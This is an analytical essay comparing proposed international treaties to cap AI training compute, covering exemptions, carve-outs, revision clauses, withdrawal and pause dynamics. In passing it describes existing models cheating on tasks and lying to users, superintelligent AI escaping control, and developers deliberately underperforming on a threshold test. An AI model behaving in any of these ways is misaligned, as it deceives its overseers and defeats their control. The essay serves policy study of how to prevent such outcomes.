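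Developers could prove that a model existed before the deadline by submitting a hash of its file to the technical body by then. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so it would identify the exact file without revealing anything about the model. A large model without a registered hash would be presumed new unless its owner could show that it was a permitted modification of an old one.

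A cut-off date would discourage only developers who meant to keep their models private from rushing to train them before a ban. If a company published a model's weights after the cut-off but before the treaty took effect, no later ban could recall them. Only a standstill on training would prevent this, and verifying it would require inspectors to have access to data centres before the treaty authorising inspections was in force.

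### Existing models in the other proposals

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty outlined by Scholefield and colleagues has no rule for existing models. Its audits of "models above the threshold" could include finished ones, but the only remedy in the outline is to pause development. If an institute found a dangerous ability in a model two years after its release, there might be no development left to pause. The treaty would also need a power to withdraw models from use, which would work only for models with private weights.

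Drafters can avoid the problem for a while by setting the limit just above the compute used to train existing models. The ban in TAISC begins slightly above the estimate for GPT-4, and the higher ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also have allowed it. PauseAI's threshold triggers regulation rather than setting a ceiling. It refers to "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", but also includes a compute figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 exceeds. Setting the limit this way works only if states act before developers train larger models, and developers have since passed the TAISC limit and probably the other two.

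## Exemptions for joint projects and approved uses

Grandfathering covers models that already exist, but some proposals would also permit training new models above the compute ceiling. One way is to set up a single official project that may do what the treaty forbids everyone else to do. The MIRI agreement instead lets its technical body exempt uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

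### The MAGIC proposal

The most detailed plan for an official project is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published in October 2023, a month before Miotti's draft treaty with Wasil. Their consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs by anyone else and control exports of AI chips themselves.

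MAGIC would have to work in steps:

1. It would experiment with models about as capable as the largest existing ones (GPT-4, at the time), looking for designs that are easier to understand and have clearer limits.
2. It would try to build a model that matches existing capabilities and is "provably safe".
3. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models.
4. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

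How far the project could go would depend on the term "provably safe", which is imprecise. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe in the way an engineer can calculate that a bridge will hold a load, so on a strict reading MAGIC would never get past the second step. If the term were read loosely, somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, and the paper does not specify who. If the project's own scientists did, they would be deciding whether their own work could continue.

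An exclusive project makes everyone else's compliance easier to check. Any run above the threshold anywhere else would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The project itself would be much harder to check. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to be among the most secure places on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet, staff who know only their own part of the work, and prison for anyone who leaks information. Those measures would make it hard for an ordinary member state to find out whether the project had skipped a required step.

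Participating countries could also exploit the plan. The plan acknowledges that a single site might slow safety research and suggests a possible alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Under that arrangement, the United States and China could each enter a national laboratory and keep competing under a shared name.

Member states might not see the project's results. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it spread, make the largest models much more capable. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. They expect the project to begin with narrow scientific tools that every member could use, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But many states would be giving up large-scale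 training for a project that their own scientists might not be allowed to join.

### Joint projects in the other texts

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil proposed MAGIC together with a global compute cap, which would let the consortium do its research without a race. Their draft treaty has the cap but not the consortium. Under Article VI, states would negotiate to create an agency that would enforce the treaty and research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to learn how to control them.

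No article of the Miotti and Wasil draft exempts this agency from the ban. Article II requires each state to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency could argue that the ban does not bind it because it is not a state, but it would be located in a country that had promised to prohibit such systems. The preamble also supports applying the ban to the agency, since it postpones human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it. If the ban does apply, the agency could not keep a copy of GPT-4 to study.

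If the drafters meant to exempt the agency, they would need to decide whether it may only study existing models or also train new ones. Letting it only study models would remove most of the contradiction and add little risk, because those models already exist.

Under TAISC, only a joint laboratory could train models with between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies have since trained models with far more compute, so experience with those models would give some idea of what to expect, as long as the laboratory used familiar methods.

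| Text | Who may go above the general limit | Limit on the exempt party |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One consortium | No fixed amount of compute; it must prove each step safe |
| TAISC | One joint laboratory | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Nobody, on a literal reading | Not applicable |
| MIRI agreement | Any developer with a carve-out | No fixed amount of compute |

*A Narrow Path* is less clear about exemptions. One reader, commenting on the plan's summary, took its proposed body, GUARD, to be a joint project with a ban on competitors. But the summary also promises to stop "anyone" from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which would presumably include GUARD. The same reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. That would be a mistake, because investors would press GUARD to release stronger models before it was sure they were safe.

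Other proposals include a shared project but exclude rivals or allow other projects to continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips with a partnership on frontier AI between governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies. China would have little reason to accept limits on its chips while its main rival's alliance went ahead. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would bring together states and AI companies, but its stated aim is to lead or share the lead in controllable AI, which implies that others would keep developing AI too. Its members would need no exemption because the plan has no ban.

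### Whether any project could be safe

People who want a complete halt object to the whole idea of a sanctioned project. MIRI starts from the claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the likeliest outcome is catastrophe. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that people could control.
2. An official project would not know either, whoever owned it and however well it guarded its buildings.
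3. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everybody, wherever it was built.
4. An exemption would let the project train models that might turn out to be superintelligent.
5. The exemption therefore permits the very danger that the treaty exists to prevent.

If training just above the compute ceiling is known to be safe, every state will ask why only the official project may do it, and if nobody knows whether it is safe, the people running the official project don't know either.

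Most supporters of a joint project would accept the first and third premises. Scher and colleagues support the first with evidence that existing models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and they write that "regulators or an international standards body" also do not know how to align advanced AI with human values. MAGIC's security measures do not solve this problem, since they mainly prevent theft and would do less to contain a model trying to escape.

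The second premise is true of what the project would know, but the risk also depends on how the project behaves. A company that stops to investigate a strange result may lose to a competitor, while a project with no competitors could spend a year investigating. A single project would also train fewer models. Suppose each large run carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. A hundred runs by competing companies would carry a total risk of about 9.5 per cent, and five runs by one project about 0.5 per cent. But the runs may not be independent. If every model above some level of ability would escape control, a single project that kept training more capable models would eventually reach that level as well.

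The fourth premise is the weakest. Companies have trained models far above the MIRI ceiling and none was a superintelligence, so a project could go some way above it without much danger. No one knows how far it could safely go, particularly with new methods. A second ceiling like the one in TAISC would make the premise much less plausible, but it would also prevent the project from building the advanced systems that MAGIC is ultimately meant to build.

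#### The need for capable models

Supporters reply that researchers need capable models to make AI safe. Some failures may appear only in strong systems, and strong systems could do part of the research. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest control problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, nobody can study those problems directly in weaker models, but building a model strong enough to show them is already dangerous.

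The disagreement is therefore about whether any model can be strong enough to speed up safety research but weak enough to control. Scher and colleagues doubt it, arguing that early human-level systems might not solve safety problems quickly and that stronger ones would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to either share human aims or do useful work under safeguards without sharing them, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. They concede that using AI for safety research might work with far more caution than the field shows today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

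Under the MIRI agreement, researchers could keep studying existing models trained with 500 times the compute ceiling. They still have much to learn from these models, which weakens the case for an exemption in the short run. The 2023 draft would take these models away, so its agency has a greater need for an exemption.

#### The need for a lawful route

Supporters also argue that states, especially those that think the danger is small, may refuse to sign a treaty that offers no legal way to continue developing frontier AI. A joint project gives a government something in return for closing its laboratories, and it gives a country with no large AI company a share in the benefits and some say over them.

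Yet the project would give states more to disagree about, including its location, its staff and who sees the results. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral place such as Singapore. A more serious problem is that if a member left, its scientists would take home what they had learned. The contracts that forbid them to work on similar projects would protect the other members only if the scientists' own government enforced those contracts. Under a plain halt, a departing state would take less new knowledge with it.

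A treaty can also allow further development without favouring one project, by letting an agency raise the limit for everybody, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes.

Barnett and Scher reject a national project even more firmly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they judge that a US government race to build advanced AI would be unacceptably risky, and that only an international halt would be acceptable. Someone who agrees that such a race is too risky but hopes for careful progress would still have good reason to prefer a shared project to a national one, because a shared project removes at least one competitor.

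### Carve-outs under the MIRI agreement

Exemptions for particular uses are meant to address a different objection, that a compute ceiling stops harmless work. Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, to continue. But their moratorium is based on compute, so an imaging model trained with enough compute would be illegal. The 2023 draft has the same problem.

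Article IV.4 of the Scher and colleagues draft lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for driverless cars, medicine, model safety tests and any other work that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can either allow a run above the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, under the body's oversight, or create a presumption that the body will approve runs in the monitored band.

The paragraph is short and leaves a good deal undecided:

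- **Criteria.** It gives no test for "safe". It is not even clear whether the Director-General must find a medical project safe, or whether medicine qualifies by being on the list.
- **Size.** It sets no upper limit. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could qualify as easily as one of 2 × 10²⁴.
- **Duration.** An emergency change to the ceiling by the Director-General lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A carve-out has no expiry date.
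- **Post-training.** A hospital that wanted to use 2 × 10²³ FLOP on an old model would exceed the post-training limit, but the amount falls inside the monitored band, where a carve-out creates only a presumption of approval. The text does not say which rule wins, although adapting an old model is probably what most medical developers would want to do.

The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall him or her. The United States or China can also veto a carve-out. The text sets no deadline for the veto, so it could come during a run or after the developer has finished the model. Inspectors from both countries would presumably have to sign as well, and the run could use only whitelisted methods.

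These checks would stop the United States or China from exempting its own companies against the other's wishes. But the two could still make a deal to exempt one driving model from each country, and states without a seat on the council could not object.

The same paragraph could also allow the kind of joint project the drafters reject. Suppose scientists from several countries asked to train a new frontier model for safety research. If the Director-General thought the project safe and neither the United States nor China objected, it could go ahead at any scale. Article I would still forbid the project from producing a superintelligence, but the training run would not be presumed to aim at one, because that presumption covers only unauthorised work.

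### A general model presented as a medical one

Suppose a company applies to train a clinical assistant with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ceiling. The assistant has to read doctors' notes, answer patients and reason about unusual cases, so 95 per cent of the training text is general and 5 per cent is medical. The company really intends to sell it to hospitals, but the finished model would also write software and plan projects about as well as a general model of the same size.

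Article IV.4 would let the Director-General approve this, since a clinical assistant is medical technology. In his 2025 talk, Scher said that the difficulty of telling harmless AI from dangerous AI is one of the main obstacles to verifying a treaty. Even complete honesty about this model's purpose would not make it easier to tell.

A rule about purpose is therefore easy to get around. A rule about training data is better, because inspectors can read the data, but a company could justify broad training data by arguing that a good doctor needs a broad education. The most useful test is already in Article VIII, which exempts research on specific applications only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Adding this condition to Article IV.4, which lacks it, would exclude the clinical assistant but still allow a model that reads X-rays and chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses.

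Inspectors could apply the condition during training. They could make the company stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for general models, and give the unfinished model tests unrelated to medicine, such as programming. If it did about as well as the largest lawful general model, it would be a general model, whatever the company called it in its application. The stop would have to be compulsory, because 10,000 H100s at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic would finish the whole run in about six days.

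The company might train the assistant to refuse questions that are not about medicine. The model would then fail the tests, but a small amount of fine-tuning can usually undo such refusals, and a run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. Testers would therefore have to try removing the refusals themselves. The carve-out could also require the company to keep the weights in a declared facility, since no article of the agreement restricts their sale.

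Refusing the company's request would harm patients less than it might seem, because the company could still adapt an existing general model within the post-training limit. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, which suggests that truly narrow work seldom needs so much compute. A developer who says a medical product needs several times the ceiling is probably planning to build a general model, and the Director-General should have to explain in writing why this company is an exception before approving its request.

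## Clauses for changing or lifting the limits

A revision changes a limit for every developer, unlike a carve-out, which lets one developer exceed it. A treaty that sets a numerical limit needs a way to revise it, because drafters can't expect the number to stay right. Better training methods make a fixed limit too generous, and progress in AI safety could one day make it needlessly strict. If states could change the limit only by ratifying a new treaty, it would probably stay the same while AI advanced.

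Whoever controls the procedure for changing a limit also controls the limit. A company that wants a higher limit can lobby the officials who propose changes, and a state that benefits from the current limit can refuse to agree to a new one.

### Who can change the number

The 2023 compute-cap draft by Miotti and Wasil relies on a yearly conference in Geneva to revisit its limits. Article III has the parties "review" the ceiling, and Article X adds that they will "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. Neither article gives a voting rule or clearly lets the conference change the limits. A state that opposed a lower ceiling could argue that the change was an amendment and needed new ratification.

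Article VI would later give an international agency the job of adjusting both thresholds. The agency could also lift the ceiling altogether if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and ASI. Because the agency would also do the research, it would be judging its own work. Lifting the ceiling would not make such systems legal, because Article II.4 separately bans AGI and ASI and has no clause for lifting that ban.

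The MIRI agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, lets its technical body change the limits. Under Article XIV, the body may change technical details unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Under Article III, its Director-General may also immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of covered chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". These emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them.

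These two routes fit together badly because an ordinary change stands unless a council member vetoes it, while an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both members approve it. If the United States or China failed to respond, only the ordinary change would survive, so the Director-General would have reason to issue both at once. The text also leaves open whether a member may veto an emergency change during the 30 days, and whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31.

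The emergency power can also be used to loosen the rules. If a state outside the agreement seemed close to superintelligence, the Director-General could decide to raise the ceiling so that members could keep up. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a developer could then perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, 260 times the old ceiling. The old ceiling would return on day 31, but the developer would still have the model it had trained. Allowing emergency changes only to tighten the rules would remove this risk.

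Only the Executive Council can make larger revisions. Amendments take effect when the United States and China agree, while other parties may only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The two could therefore raise the ceiling for themselves and keep it for everyone else. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule protects the agreement against short-term pressure to loosen it. The rule does help when one government is under pressure, but it can't prevent the two from striking a bargain.

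Some kind of veto for the strongest states may be unavoidable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements enforced through security devices inside AI chips. A country that makes its own chips could leave the devices out if it disliked a threshold. The paper concludes that states would have to keep renegotiating thresholds, up or down, for as long as the agreement lasted.

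Drafters could reduce bargaining over a compute limit by tying it to a measurement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without full approval from Parliament. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. A treaty could do this by formula. If the compute needed for a given test score fell from 8 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling would fall to a quarter of its old value without a vote. But developers, who mostly want a high ceiling, would then have a reason to make their models do badly on that test.

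### One alarming model under two drafts

Suppose an American company trains a model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the ceiling in both drafts, and the finished model does AI research better than most specialists. Under the MIRI agreement, the ceiling could change as follows:

1. The technical body finds the ability. Article XIII lets it test models from declared training runs to see whether the thresholds need revising, but does not oblige it to test every model or to act on any particular score.
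2. The Director-General lowers the ceiling the same day, perhaps to 10²³ FLOP.
3. The United States and China have 30 days to approve the change. The United States might refuse because its company is ahead, or China because it wants to train a similar model.
4. If either refuses, the ceiling returns to 10²⁴ FLOP.

Runs within the monitored band need both inspectors' approval, so one cautious government could impose a lower ceiling in practice even if the other refused to agree to it. If the United States blocked the change, for example, the Chinese inspector could still refuse every run above 10²³ FLOP.

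This would not work if the model had needed only 10²² FLOP, because developers need no approval below that. The Director-General would then have to lower both the monitored threshold and the minimum size at which owners must declare their clusters. The 30 days could run out before any register listed the newly covered clusters, because Article V lets states wait up to 90 days between updates.

None of these changes would stop the company from running the alarming model, because the MIRI thresholds apply only to training.

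The 2023 draft would act more slowly but would apply to the model itself. The parties could lower the ceiling at their next meeting, which might be almost a year away. By then, a developer with a thousand H100s at half speed could train nearly eighty models of the same size. Once the ceiling was below 4 × 10²³ FLOP, however, states would have to ban possession and use of the model as well. The American government could act sooner by treating the model as AGI or as "highly dangerous" under Article II.4, but if it wanted to keep the model, it could dispute both labels.

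A better emergency clause would keep a stricter limit in force until both council members voted to end it. The drafters might object because they worry about overzealous officials imposing misguided restrictions, and under this clause the Director-General would need only one government's support to keep research shut down. Capping each emergency cut at, say, a factor of ten would reduce that danger.

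### Conditions for loosening a limit

Lowering a ceiling is mostly a question of speed. Raising one requires states to agree that the danger has fallen, and they may never have agreed on what the danger was. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls the test for raising a ceiling a relaxation condition and proposes four criteria for choosing one:

- **Accuracy.** States should be able to meet the condition only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
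- **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether states have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government that changes its mind should have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent.** Earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

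| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
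| Later body sets the condition | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option that Finke grades high on accuracy, but it is hard to write as a treaty condition. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the system to the public. A condition based on the closed test would have let states raise the ceiling for a system that was not robust.

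A condition based on incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A year without incidents involving permitted models would also show little about models not yet trained.

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

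The weakness of this plan is that the agreement presumably ends if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to resume the race could therefore reject every proposal and wait. The plan would then amount to a fixed time limit, which Finke grades low on accuracy, partly because developers would spend the last years preparing for it to expire. A clause that continued the limits until the parties agreed on conditions would avoid this, but fewer governments might sign.

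Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting their limits, including a safety research field with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. These conditions appear in the body of their paper but not in any article of the agreement, so inspectors would have no basis for checking them, and the United States and China could lift the limits without meeting any of them.

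### Duration and withdrawal

| | 2023 compute-cap draft | MIRI agreement | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| If the parties cannot agree on a change | Limits stay | Limits stay | Limits probably end |
| Notice before leaving | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a departing state | No rule | Removed or disabled | No rule |

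All three let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its interests, as several nuclear treaties do. The notice periods differ because they protect different people. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading members. The members would need to leave quickly enough to stay ahead, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If there were no such outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

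The MIRI agreement's twelve-month withdrawal period protects the states that stay. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making machines. It can still be attacked after it leaves if it tries to build ASI. Scher and colleagues would deal with a dangerous outsider by pressuring it, so they have no reason to make leaving easy.

Without the rule on chips, a notice period only warns other states that a member is leaving. A state with 100,000 H100s could wait out the six months in the 2023 draft and perform 10²⁴ FLOP within about three hours of leaving. The MIRI rule addresses this for most countries, but it is hard to imagine the United States surrendering its data centres and chip factories because it had decided to leave. A departing member of the Executive Council could also obstruct the rule by rejecting every proposed place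 for the chips, since the council must approve these places by consensus.

The drafters mention stronger measures they left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently. Chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working. States could also put their main data centres in third countries, where others could seize them.

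### Compute growth during a pause

Some people who want to slow AI down doubt that an indefinite pause could last. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, instead recommends a temporary one, called Plan A. The project is a nonprofit, and the plan's six authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

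*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a permanent pause because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse political conditions, and because the risk of somebody secretly building a superintelligence would grow the longer the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues partly agree, writing that leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

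A temporary pause has a different problem if the number of chips keeps growing, because AI could then advance much faster once the pause ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the extra chips to dry wood piled up near a fire. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway process of AI improving AI about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

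Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction of data centres to deter cheating. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other to keep working. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before a country resorts to destroying data centres.

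#### The clock in a pause

The economics paper *Agreements Have a Clock* models how growing compute weakens a pause. Two countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, doubling compute every six months. If the country that is six months behind secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries had not changed. The leader has to discover and respond to the secret research within that time.

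The paper then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. In its example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Monitoring produces on average *m* discoveries a month, and the leader has *w* months to respond. The argument has three steps:

1. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and a cheater who is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating does not pay if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
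2. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than it gains from restraint, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so *m* can be at most 0.056.
3. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Will both countries cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
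| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, less than a third of Plan A's five-year pause. That period depends heavily on the paper's illustrative numbers. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. Requiring equal safety research from both countries, and verifying it, extends the period to 25.5 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the agreement would fail at the start unless monitoring became cheaper.

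The example is probably too pessimistic about Plan A because it assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. According to Forethought, the plan's compute grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034, so the time available to respond would shrink more slowly. The model also includes only one response to cheating, resuming research, and omits the threat to destroy data centres. It is too optimistic in another respect, because deterrence in the model means only that cheating is not worthwhile on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed.

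Forethought would rather stop hardware growth and let capability rise slowly through better software. Companies can add chips later if this goes badly, whereas governments would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already allowed. The drawback is that secret projects can steal software more easily than chips.

Under the MIRI agreement, compute would also keep growing unless the council limited chip production, though the ban on research into better chips would slow that growth. Its first review conference would meet after three years, well past the date in the paper's example. The paper suggests a detection standard that tightens over time. A treaty could set the schedule in advance, for example by requiring inspectors to be able to find a secret training run within six months at first and within three months by the third year. Stricter monitoring would then take effect on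 schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it.
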